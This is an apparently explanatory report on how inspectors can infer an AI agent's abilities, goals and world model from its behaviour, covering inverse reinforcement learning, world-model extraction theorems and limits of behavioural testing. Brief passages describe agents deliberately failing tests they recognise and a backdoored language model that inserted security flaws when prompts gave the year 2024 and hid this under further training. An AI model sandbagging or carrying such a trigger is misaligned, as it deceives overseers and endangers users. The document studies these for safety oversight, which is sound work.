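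New abilities are fairly easy to notice in recordings, because the agent eventually does something that the old model forbids. Lost abilities are much harder to notice, because a record of successful actions leaves out those the agent can no longer take. To find them, the method looks for detours, assuming that the agent can operate in a mode where it always takes the shortest route to its goal. If the old model gives a route of four steps and the updated agent takes six, something on the shorter route has probably stopped working. The most likely cause is the first step where the two routes differ, and the program then queries the agent only about the likely causes.

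When half the entries in the Rovers model had changed, this method took 61 queries, while questioning the agent from scratch took 316 to reach the same accuracy. The drawback is that the program checks an entry only when the recording suggests that it has changed, and the recording contained only ten actions in these tests. When more than half the entries had changed, the resulting models were at least 70% accurate in five of the six domains.

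This shortcut is usually not worth taking in a safety review. In the original experiments, complete questioning of the Rovers agent took 370 queries at about five milliseconds each, or less than two seconds in total. Many learned agents also have no mode that guarantees the shortest route, so the method could miss abilities they have lost. The shortcut makes sense when each query takes a lot of time or effort, for example with a physical robot or a slow language model.

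### Language-model agents and invented vocabularies

The most recent extension covers agents with much less orderly behaviour. In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) give an agent an *intent*, such as "get the blue key", let it try, and record the situation before and after. Their program builds two models from these records. The pessimistic model makes predictions only for situations in which the agent has tried that intent. The optimistic model also allows any result seen so far to occur in untried situations.

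Suppose the agent has tried to get the key from the north-west and south-west of a room but never from the north-east. The pessimistic model makes no prediction for the north-east, while the optimistic one allows for both success and failure there. A search program looks for sequences of intents that lead to such disagreements, and the agent's attempts at them supply the missing data. If the two models agree and every possible outcome has appeared in the data, both match the agent. In practice nobody can be sure that every outcome has appeared, so the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

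The researchers tested three learned or language-model agents in this way, along with several others:

| Agent | Intent | What the learned model showed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini in a small grid with keys, doors and lava | Go to the north-west | Works 10% of the time; picks up an unneeded key and opens an unnecessary door |
| GPT-4.1-mini in the same grid | Get the blue key in the south-west | Works 80% of the time from the north-west, but fails when the agent starts near the key |
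| Llama-3.1-8B controlling a simulated robot arm | Put the green block on the yellow one | Works about 6% of the time; picks up the whole tower 40% of the time |

The third agent had learned to cook in a simulated kitchen through reinforcement learning. These language models are small and old, and newer ones would probably do much better. The failure near the key is still a good argument for automatic questioning, because a human tester would probably assume the shortest trip was the easiest and skip testing it.

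The models' predictions had about 60% less error than those from random exploration in the grid and the kitchen, but only about 20% less for the robot arm, whose behaviour was very erratic. Bramblett and colleagues' error measure left out conditions under which the agent never achieved its intent, which a safety reviewer would want to see. The pessimistic model may also be hard to read, because it can end up listing every situation in which it applies, and 20 yes-or-no facts allow more than a million situations.

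All these methods need someone to supply a vocabulary. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to generate one. The program searches for two attempts at the same skill that the current vocabulary describes in the same way, although one succeeded and the other failed. It then shows the model photographs from both attempts and prompts it for a fact that would distinguish them. If a robot poured from a teapot once but failed another time, the answer might be "the robot is holding the teapot". The program keeps the new fact only if it helps to explain the data. The method produced usable plans for new tasks in simulation and on two real robots.

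This deals with the silent failure in which the user has no word for weight, but only if somebody has recorded both a success and a failure and the difference is visible in a photograph. It also adds another black box, the vision-language model that judges whether each fact is true, so that model's output determines what counts as "holding the teapot". Yang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learned model is unlikely to miss many feasible transitions. The proof assumes independent random samples, but their program chooses which skills to try.

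### What the agent can do and what it will choose

An accurate list of a robot's abilities, such as the delivery robot's ability to open doors and climb stairs, does not predict which action it will take. This is the main objection to the approach, and it is correct for the original module, because the agent only carries out a plan that the module writes. An action model would describe cars A and B identically, because they have the same brakes and differ only in when they brake. Bramblett and colleagues make a similar criticism of models of basic actions, which they say cannot show what an agent can achieve through its own planning.

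Capability models do better. Given the intent "stop before the obstacle", car A succeeds and car B fails above 10 metres per second, so a vocabulary that distinguishes those speeds would reveal the flaw. Capability models can also record an agent's preferences. When Bramblett and colleagues told one planning agent to place block A, it always put A on C if C was clear and on B otherwise.

But the tester still chooses what the agent is trying to do, so a model of what happens when an agent is told to fetch a key does not show whether it would go after the key while it was supposed to be cleaning the kitchen. For the language-model agents, the records also contain only the start and end of each attempt. A car that ran a red light on its way to the depot would have the same entry as one that waited, unless the vocabulary for describing the end state included the offence. And an agent that recognises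 a test might deliberately fail, in which case the model would understate what the agent can do.

A model of what an agent can do is most useful for ruling things out. Suppose a hospital wants to be sure that its delivery robot never leaves a medicine cabinet open with nobody in the room. A planner can search the action model for any sequence of actions that ends that way. If it finds one, the robot might still never choose it, and checking that would require knowing more about the robot's policy or goals. If no such sequence exists, the robot can't leave the cabinet open and unattended, whatever it chooses to do. That conclusion is stronger than anything a partly accurate copy of the policy could support, but it depends on the agent's maker supplying a complete list of actions.

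## Inferring an agent's goals and its knowledge of the world from its choices

The hospital delivery robot's goals and its predictions about what will happen determine whether it would ever leave the medicine cabinet open with nobody in the room. An outsider can't observe them directly, but may be able to infer them from the robot's choices.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, set out how an agent's policy and goal are related to a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next given the present state and an action. Each of three methods starts from two of these and derives the third:

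| Starting point | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | Policy | Planning |
| World model and policy | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Goal and policy | World model | Richens and colleagues |

An inspector can learn something about an agent's policy from a record of its behaviour, but to infer its goals she also needs to know what it believes, and vice versa. Suppose a robot avoids a corridor. If she knows that its map shows the corridor as open, she can infer that going there earns it less reward. If she knows instead that its only goal is to reach the far end quickly, she can infer that it predicts the corridor will be blocked. If she knows neither, both explanations fit its behaviour.

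### Working backwards to a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would make an agent's observed behaviour a good choice. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that engineers mostly use it to train new agents. Nobody knows how to write down a good reward for scrambling an egg, but an algorithm can infer one from the behaviour of people who do it well and then use it to train a robot.

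An inspector would want to know an agent's reward because it may still apply in situations that were not recorded. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, contrasts learning the reward with copying behaviour, which might learn only to turn right at one particular junction. Economists use nearly the same mathematics to predict behaviour in unrecorded conditions. Denmark had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that there was little record of behaviour under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then calculated what the same people would do under other tax rates.

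A common version of the method describes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of delay and number of hard stops. It then repeats these steps:

1. Guess the weights.
2. Use the world model to work out how an agent with that reward would behave.
3. Compare each feature's total in the recordings with its total in the predicted behaviour.
4. Change each weight in proportion to the difference, and go back to step 2.

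If the real vehicle brakes hard twice per trip and the predicted one five times, the difference is −3. The algorithm lowers the weight on hard stops, which penalizes them more, so the next predicted vehicle brakes hard less often.

The result can be easy to read, for instance that the agent treats one hard stop as being as bad as two minutes of delay, but the method doesn't guarantee this. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Its reward function has 360 million parameters, so it is no easier to inspect than a large neural network.

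### Several goals for one robot

The main difficulty is that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. For example, a robot might work in a hospital with three locations in a row: a depot, a corridor and a ward. At each step, it can stay or move to a neighbouring location, and it collects the reward for the location it ends up in. The discount factor γ is 0.9. In every recording, the robot goes from the depot through the corridor to the ward and stays there.

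Each row of this table gives a reward for which that behaviour is optimal:

| Possible goal | Depot | Corridor | Ward | What the robot does if the ward is locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the ward | 0 | 0 | 1 | Has no preference |
| Get away from the depot | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Waits in the corridor |
| Be in the ward, but avoid the corridor | 0 | −5 | 1 | Waits in the depot |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Has no preference |

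In the third row, the robot loses 5 by crossing the corridor but then collects 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 in the ward, so the trip is worth 4, compared with 0 for staying in the depot. In the last row, nothing earns a reward, so every policy is optimal, including this one.

If the corridor is a fire exit, the hospital will want to know whether the robot would wait there when it finds the ward locked. The hospital can't tell from the recordings, but a tester who locks the door and watches will probably find out in one run. Richens and colleagues cite a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that an observer can fully determine an agent's reward only by knowing its optimal policy in several environments. That is practical for a robot with three locations, but much harder for a car whose environment could differ in thousands of ways.

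### How much of the reward an observer can recover

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that never does. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model of noisy choice, the probability of an action depends on how good it is:

$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$

Here Q is the Q-function, assuming optimal choices after action a, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, the hospital robot would leave the depot at a given step 71% of the time if its goal were to be in the ward, 72% if its goal were to get away from the depot, and 60% if it were also avoiding the corridor. An observer could tell the third goal from the others fairly quickly, but separating the first two would take thousands of observations. If a deployed agent always takes its highest-rated action, an observer can't use these differences in frequency to infer its goal.

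Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains about a Boltzmann-rational agent's reward, even if the observer knows its policy perfectly. Two kinds of change to the reward do not affect the policy.

One is *potential shaping*, which assigns each state any number Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 2 for the corridor and 0 elsewhere. The robot then gets an extra 1.8 for entering the corridor and loses 2 for leaving it. If it leaves at the next step, discounting reduces that loss to 1.8, which cancels the gain. If it stays longer, it loses 0.2 for each extra step, and the discounted total is still zero. The robot behaves exactly as before, but someone who read the new reward might conclude that the corridor attracts it.

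The other change redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes without altering the average. Suppose a vehicle that squeezes past a cyclist on a dry road has a 1% chance of hitting her. A reward of −100 for each collision averages −1 per pass, the same as a reward of −1 for every pass whether or not there is a collision. If passing saves time worth 5, the vehicle will pass under either reward, so its behaviour on dry roads doesn't show which one it has. On an icy day, when the chance of a collision is 10%, the first reward averages −10 per pass and the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. Under the second reward, which is still −1, the vehicle would pass.

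While the environment stays the same, neither ambiguity harms prediction, because every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order. But Skalse and Abate prove that this is no longer guaranteed if the probability of any outcome changes in even one state, or if someone applies the reward with a different discount. However small the change, some of the rewards that fit the original behaviour will then differ by the maximum possible on Skalse and Abate's measure. This is a worst case, and an inferred reward may often carry over well in practice, but the inspector wanted the reward in order to predict behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

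Stronger assumptions reduce the ambiguity. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if the reward depends only on the state, and the environment satisfies a further condition, the observer can recover the reward up to an added constant. A state-only reward would exclude a reward for the act of squeezing past a cyclist. The observer can't test this assumption from the behaviour, which would look the same without it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to continuous states and actions, and shows that the reward can also take any value in situations that never arise while the agent is in control. If a child never runs in front of the vehicle, the observer can't infer the reward for hitting a child from the vehicle's driving.

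The observer must also assume something about how well the agent pursues its reward. Skalse and Abate show that if she assumes perfect optimality, any error in that assumption removes the guarantee of a correct inference. If she instead assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational, she can still identify the optimal policy as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other in every state. She can be sure of ranking all policies correctly only if she is wrong about nothing except the amount of noise in the agent's choices. Both guarantees fail if she has the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of the world, and an outsider seldom knows the discount factor that a company used in training.

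*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that if the observer leaves out part of the state, the inferred reward can reflect the agent's beliefs and constraints as well as its preferences. For example, if a van avoids a street because its map shows roadworks, an observer who leaves out the map would infer that the van dislikes the street.

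### Telling goals from errors

All this assumes that the observer knows roughly how competent the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't. They describe an agent as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy, so π = p(R). The planner includes all the agent's skill and systematic mistakes.

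Any reward is then compatible with any policy, because some planner will always produce that policy from that reward. The hospital robot might be competent and have the goal of being in the ward, or it might equally have the goal of staying out and always choose the worst possible action. Observing it in more environments does not necessarily help, because an agent that does the opposite of what its reward favours will do so in all of them.

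The usual response to this sort of problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that this doesn't solve it. They construct three explanations that nobody would accept:

- The reward is always zero, and the planner outputs the observed policy regardless.
- The agent earns 1 for doing whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward.
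- The agent loses 1 for doing whatever it does, and the planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these three explanations takes only a few lines of code on top of a description of the policy. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running the planner on the reward has to reproduce the policy. The three are therefore among the simplest. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds almost no code, so we can't use simplicity to tell a sensible goal from its opposite. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

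Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would accept is more complex than these three, because it has to specify which mistakes the agent makes and how badly. They call this a conjecture and support it with evidence about human psychology, for example that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible goal or error.

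As with people, it can be hard to tell an agent's goals from its mistakes. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level may have been competently heading for the right-hand end, or it may have been after the coin and made a strange mistake. Most people choose the first explanation because the agent was otherwise so skilful. That seems sensible, but it assumes that skilled agents don't fail at one simple thing.

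Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so the distinction between its goals and its knowledge matters little to someone who only wants predictions in a familiar environment. It matters a great deal to an engineer after a crash, who should improve the car's perception if it misjudged the gap, but change its reward if it judged the gap correctly and accepted the risk. Developers can rule out some explanations because they know that training pushes an agent towards more reward, but that knowledge doesn't come from the agent's behaviour.

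### Agents that accept many goals

Richens and colleagues avoid having to infer the goal by considering agents that accept a goal as an instruction. The analyst sets the goal, observes what the agent chooses and infers what its policy implies about the world.

A goal here is a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The goal's *depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot will choose whichever is more likely to work.

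The agent's *failure rate*, δ, compares it with the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta) \times P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.04, this agent must succeed at least 76.8% of the time. It may use any method, and we don't need to know how it learned.

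The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the whole state and always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Write P for the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues prove that an analyst can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

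$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$

For P = 0.3, n = 50 and δ = 0.04, this is √(0.42/47.04), or about 0.09. The estimate would therefore lie between about 0.21 and 0.39. Other values show what the accuracy depends on:

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.009 |
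| 0.001 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.007 |

Estimates are only slightly worse for an agent that fails much more often, while a hundredfold increase in depth makes them ten times as accurate. The last row is the worrying one for safety because the possible error is more than six times the probability itself, so the recovered model could omit an event that happens once in a thousand attempts. Guaranteeing an error of at most half that probability would require an agent that can handle goals with more than 8,000 subgoals.

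### How either-or queries reveal a probability

In the proof, an analyst offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's attempt to grip a cup succeeds with probability 0.3, and the analyst wants to find that number. She gives the robot a goal that involves 20 attempts. The robot can achieve it either by taking action a first and then succeeding at most r times, or by taking action b first and then succeeding more than r times. Its first action shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely.

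She then repeats the query with different values of r:

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 76% | b |
| 5 | 42% | 58% | b |
| 6 | 61% | 39% | a |
| 7 | 77% | 23% | a |

A perfect agent switches from b to a at r = 6, which gives an estimate of (6 − ½)/20 = 0.275, close to the true 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.04 must also switch there, because none of these choices is close enough for it to take the worse bet. With δ = 0.4, it could switch at 5, 6 or 7, giving estimates from 0.225 to 0.325.

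The analyst needs only the robot's first action, so the robot never has to make the 20 attempts. The analyst also needs no access to the robot's weights. Because the probability is inferred from the agent's choices, it can reflect errors in the agent's knowledge. The action models that Verma and colleagues learn by questioning an agent instead describe what happens when the agent carries out a plan in a simulator.

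Each attempt counts as two subgoals, getting into position and then obtaining the required result. The first action adds one more to the total, so twenty attempts need a depth of 41.

### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training.

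In the simpler version, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. For the robot with P = 0.3, one success (30%) is more likely than four failures in a row (24%) but less likely than three (34%). If a perfect agent picks the more likely option each time, those two choices are enough to place P between 0.28 and 0.32.

The average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

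| Goal depth in the queries | Agents trained on 500 steps | Agents trained on 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

If an action has five equally likely outcomes, each has a probability of 0.2. On that scale, the errors are small enough for the recovered models of the better-trained agents to be useful, but not those of the least-trained agents.

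Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem's condition did not hold for any useful value of δ and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error still fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, where n is now the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. This is encouraging, because real agents are likely to fail badly at some tasks too.

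However, all these agents planned with an explicit world model learned from their training data. The extraction method had no access to that model, but the experiment shows only that the method can recover a model from an agent built around one. Recovering one from a neural network trained without any explicit model would be more surprising and more useful. The theorem covers such a network if it is competent enough, but the experiment didn't test one.

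Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 hardly reduced the error for the least-trained agents, probably because the queries had already recovered the agents' own predictions, which were wrong.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that the method fails if an agent pursues only immediate results. When every goal must be achieved by the very next state, even a perfect agent's choices give an analyst no bound on any transition probability.

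An agent's choices reveal only which action is best. If every action has the same chance of producing the desired result, any choice is optimal, whether that chance is 1% or 99%. With longer goals, the analyst can make the agent compare one probability with another, such as the chance of one success with the chance of three failures in a row.

Some safety-critical controllers are close to this case. A system that corrects a vehicle's steering ten times a second and aims only to reduce the present error could work without representing what will happen later. An inspector would learn more about such a controller by copying its policy into a decision tree than by looking for a world model.

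### What the recovered model describes

The main theorem concerns the true behaviour of the environment, and it applies because a competent agent's choices have to match the real probabilities reasonably well. An inspector, though, may be more interested in where the agent's predictions are wrong. If a car's planner assumes dry-road braking distances, the car will fail at goals that involve stopping on ice, so the theorem's guarantee will not hold there.

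To recover the agent's own beliefs, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent has a world model and that its choices are nearly optimal according to that model, even if the model is wrong. This replaces the assumption of competence. The same queries then recover the agent's model with the same bound on the error. If the car's planner put the chance of stopping in time at 95% when the real chance on ice was 40%, the car's choices between bets would reveal the 95% estimate.

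This version would be very useful in a safety review, but it assumes much of what an inspector might want to find out. Suppose the queries give 95% and measurements on a test track give 40%. The inspector has found a dangerous discrepancy. The car may have a false belief about ice, or it may have an accurate model but plan badly with it. The queries alone can't distinguish these explanations, for much the same reason that observers have trouble distinguishing goals from errors.

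Neither version shows how the agent uses its model. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains enough information to calculate the probabilities, but not that the agent consults them when it plans. Similarly, a reader could calculate the chance of each result from a bookmaker's complete list of odds, whether the bookmaker used a statistical model or copied a rival.

The method may also miss things the agent knows. If an agent has learned an accurate model but plans poorly, its choices may not reflect the model, and a white-box method might do better. The paper nevertheless suggests that the method could help people oversee very capable agents, because the recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks. It suggests that people could use such a model to check plans in environments they don't understand well themselves.

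### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions: that the agent chooses deterministically and that it sees the whole state.

For a random agent, the analyst looks for the point at which action a becomes more likely than action b. An outsider could estimate that point by repeating each query many times. The failure rate must be below one half, because otherwise an agent that tossed a coin on every query could meet the requirement without revealing anything. The guarantee is also weaker than for an agent that always makes the same choice when given the same query. With P = 0.3, δ = 0.04 and a depth of 51, the largest possible error is about 0.17 instead of 0.09.

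Cifuentes also proves that much simpler goals can be enough. In the original proof, "at most six successes in 20 attempts" covers 60,460 sequences, whereas a choice between one run of successes and one run of failures involves only two. Such choices are enough for agents that don't choose at random and have a failure rate below one half, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

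The result on hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no time limit and the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right place. The agent needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it chooses between the bets. Cifuentes points out that the agent could achieve such a goal without knowing it had done so, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

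The goals also refer to the true state of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities. The extension provides little reassurance about a car that must react within two seconds to a pedestrian hidden behind a van, because the car's situation is very different from that of an agent with unlimited time.

### How far this is from a vehicle or robot

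Most deployed vehicles do not accept the kind of goal these queries need. A passenger can set a destination, but she can't instruct the car to skid at most six times in 20 attempts. Agents built around language models accept instructions of almost any form, but the analyst would still need evidence that they can handle long sequences of subgoals and that they are pursuing the goal she set.

The test environment was also far smaller than a driving task, with only 20 states and five actions. A six-feature driving policy could distinguish 64 million situations. With five acceleration levels, that gives 320 million state-action pairs, each with several possible outcomes. An analyst would have to choose a few that matter.

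Real surroundings also change in ways that the theorem excludes. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that physical agents move between homes, offices and warehouses with different layouts and physical conditions, usually see only part of the state, and may have no easy way to reset and try again. An agent in a new building has to learn from experience how things work there, so its model of the world may be different an hour after it arrives.

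The requirement that the agent can get from any state to any other is perhaps the most serious obstacle for safety. The worst accidents violate it, because nobody can undo a fatal crash. A simulator can add a reset, but the queries are then about a world where crashes are reversible, and an agent might reasonably choose differently there.

The method looks more practical for repeatable events that lead up to an accident, such as a wheel slipping on a wet floor. If a warehouse robot can follow multi-step instructions, its operator could query it about a few of these events and compare the results with measurements. If the robot's choices implied that its wheels slip once in 50 turns when they actually slip once in 10, the operator would have good reason to keep it off wet floors until someone had explained the discrepancy.

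## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Premise 4 in the case for inspection is that people can obtain a readable model that stays faithful in untested situations. Each method that builds such a model from behaviour assumes something about the agent, such as a limited number of internal states or a complete vocabulary. Results from the 1950s show that no method can avoid making such an assumption.

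### Machines that no test can tell apart

Two systems are *behaviourally equivalent* if they respond identically to every possible input or, if they have a memory, to every possible sequence of inputs. For example, a car that calculates its stopping distance as $v + v^2/10$ is equivalent to one that looks it up in a table filled in with the same formula. A braking controller with one "braking" state is also equivalent to a controller with two, "braking because a pedestrian is in view" and "braking because a van may be hiding a pedestrian", if both states respond in the same way to whatever the camera shows next.

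In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can learn about a finite-state machine by choosing its inputs and recording its outputs. At best, the experimenter can identify the machine up to equivalence. Every group of equivalent machines has a smallest member, unique except for the names of its states, and experiments can recover no more than that. This smallest machine does not distinguish between the two reasons for braking, but it still predicts every action correctly.

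Moore's other, more troublesome result is that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently on a further test. We can construct one by adding to the original machine a counter that changes its behaviour just after the experiment ends. The controller that releases the brake after ten frames of an unmoving van works like this, and a tester who stopped at nine frames would have missed the release. The experimenter can rule out such machines only by knowing in advance the maximum number of states the real one could have.

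With that knowledge, a tester can run a conclusive test. If two states of a machine with n states differ at all, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. The same limit applies when comparing two machines, with n as their combined number of states. Suppose a tester has the two-state model of the braking controller and knows that the real controller has at most eleven states. Together they have at most thirteen, so if the model is wrong, some sequence of at most twelve frames will reveal the error. With three kinds of frame, there are 3¹² = 531,441 sequences of twelve. At ten frames a second, the tester could run them all on a single controller in about a week, if the controller can be reset before each one.

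If the limit were 30 states instead of eleven, the tester would need sequences of 31 frames, and there are more than 600 trillion of those. Smaller sets of tests exist, but their size still grows exponentially with the number of states the model might be missing. The network that learned to drive by self-play has a memory layer of 256 units. Even if each unit could only be on or off, the network would have 2²⁵⁶ memory states, or about 10⁷⁷, so knowing the limit would not help.

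### A six-digit trigger

A small machine can take a very long time to identify. Moore's example was a combination lock. A lock with a six-digit combination needs only seven states, which count how many correct digits someone has just entered. But the lock stays shut after every wrong code, so each failure rules out only that code, and finding the right one can take a million tries. An experimenter can overlap the codes so that each new digit completes another one, but trying them all still takes about a million key presses.

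Behavioural testing can also miss a rare hidden trigger. Suppose an agent behaves well except after it sees one particular six-digit code. A tester who tries 100,000 different codes has a 10% chance of finding it. If the trigger were instead a phrase of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10¹⁶ possibilities, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 317 years.

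If the trigger is as rare in use as in testing, this may not matter much, because an agent that fails once in a million runs is about as safe as its test record suggests. Triggers are dangerous when they are rare in tests but common afterwards, or when somebody can enter them on purpose. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A tester in 2023 might never have typed "2024" in a prompt, but it would have appeared in users' prompts every day from January. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against attacks often taught the model to hide it better. An agent that has learned to recognise tests also has this kind of trigger, even if nobody planted it.

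A locksmith can open the back of a mechanical lock and read the combination from the wheels without trying any codes. Barez and colleagues report a partly comparable result for the model with the hidden year: simple classifiers that read the model's activations could detect whether the trigger was active. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, such a classifier would score the one with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time. This makes it useful as an alarm on a deployed model, but because it detects only a trigger that is already present, it would not have shown a tester which year to type.

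### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even if two systems respond identically to everything, how they work matters to whether they are intelligent. He had in mind Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Block imagined a machine that stores a list of every possible one-hour conversation in which its side sounds sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and continues in this way until the hour is up. Such a machine would pass the Turing test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because whoever compiled the list had done all the thinking.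 He still thought that Martians whose minds worked on principles quite different from ours could be intelligent.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, thinks Block dismissed his table-lookup machine too quickly. An automatic procedure, rather than a person, could produce the table from a computer model of a human mind, by rewriting the model as a program that stores all its answers in advance. McDermott argues that if we were willing to say the model thinks, we could not simply assume that the rewritten version doesn't. In any case, the table would be impossibly large. With his limit of 500 characters per remark, and only 30 different characters, it would need a reply to each of about 10⁷³⁸ possible opening remarks.

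We don't have to decide who is right to judge safety, because a lookup table that controlled a car exactly as a careful driver would, in every possible situation, would be just as safe. The mechanism matters in practice because we only ever observe part of an agent's behaviour. We infer the rest, and whether those inferences are sound depends on how the agent works.

Suppose a car chooses its action from a table of 64 million unrelated entries, one for each situation it can distinguish. Testers check a million of them at random and find no mistakes. By the 3/n bound, up to about 190 entries in the whole table could still be wrong, and the testers would not know which. Now suppose they know instead that the car, travelling at speed $v$, brakes at a distance of $av + bv^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are fixed numbers. Two measurements at different speeds are then enough to predict its braking at any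 speed. If the car brakes at 20 metres when travelling at 10 metres per second and at 60 metres when travelling at 20, then $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$. If the second distance is 40 metres, then $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, and the testers have found car B's dangerous rule. But they must already know that the rule has this form, because the two measurements cannot show it.

Learned networks fall somewhere between the table and the formula. They often respond to similar situations in similar ways, which is why testing them works as well as it does, but nobody can say in advance when they will respond differently.

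Mechanism can also matter when the agent is about to change, because two equivalent systems may respond differently to the same retraining and so stop being equivalent. Barez and colleagues add that an update can alter the mechanism behind a behaviour without changing the measured performance, so repeating the old tests might not reveal the change.

### Watching and intervening

An observer who can intervene can answer many questions that recordings leave open, even without the weights. The two maze agents studied by Déletang and colleagues looked alike until the researchers moved the reward pill. Moving it showed that agent A had been following the floor, and more recordings would not have revealed this.

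Write T for the direction the agent takes, R for the side the pill is on and F for the type of floor. An observer who only watches can estimate how often the agent goes left when the pill is on the left:

$P(T{=}\text{left} \mid R{=}\text{left}) = \sum_f P(T{=}\text{left} \mid F{=}f, R{=}\text{left})\,P(F{=}f \mid R{=}\text{left})$

In the recorded mazes, a pill on the left always came with the same floor. That floor therefore has a weight of 1 in the sum and the other has a weight of 0, and agent A scores 99.6%. If the experimenter places the pill regardless of the floor, each floor counts according to how common it is overall:

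$P(T{=}\text{left} \mid do(R{=}\text{left})) = \sum_f P(T{=}\text{left} \mid F{=}f, R{=}\text{left})\,P(F{=}f)$

Here "do" means that the experimenter set the pill's position. Each floor now has a weight of one half. Agent A goes left 99.6% of the time on one floor and about 1% of the time on the other, so the sum is about 50%. The researchers estimated 54% for a pill on the left and 47% for one on the right. To calculate this sum, an observer must know what the agent does when the pill is on the left and the floor is the "wrong" one. No recording contains that combination, so more recordings of the same kind would not help.

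Déletang and colleagues list five other questions that they say observation alone cannot answer. One is whether an agent stores information in its own memory or in its surroundings. Suppose a sign at the entrance to a corridor shows a delivery robot which way to turn at the far end. The robot might keep the instruction in memory, or it might drive along the left wall when it has to turn left, then turn towards the nearer wall at the end. Both kinds of robot always arrive if nothing disturbs them. If a tester pushes each robot to the opposite wall halfway along, the first still turns the right way and the second goes wrong. A hospital would want to know which kind it had bought, because people in a busy corridor will often push it off course.

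Their method uses a simulator in which a single random number, the seed, determines every chance event. An analyst can therefore replay a run exactly, or rewind it to any step, change one thing and let it continue. An accident investigator, for example, could move the pedestrian a metre to the left, leave everything else as it was, and see what would have happened in that particular run. This requires a working copy of the agent from the manufacturer, not just a log of the drive, but it doesn't require the agent's weights.

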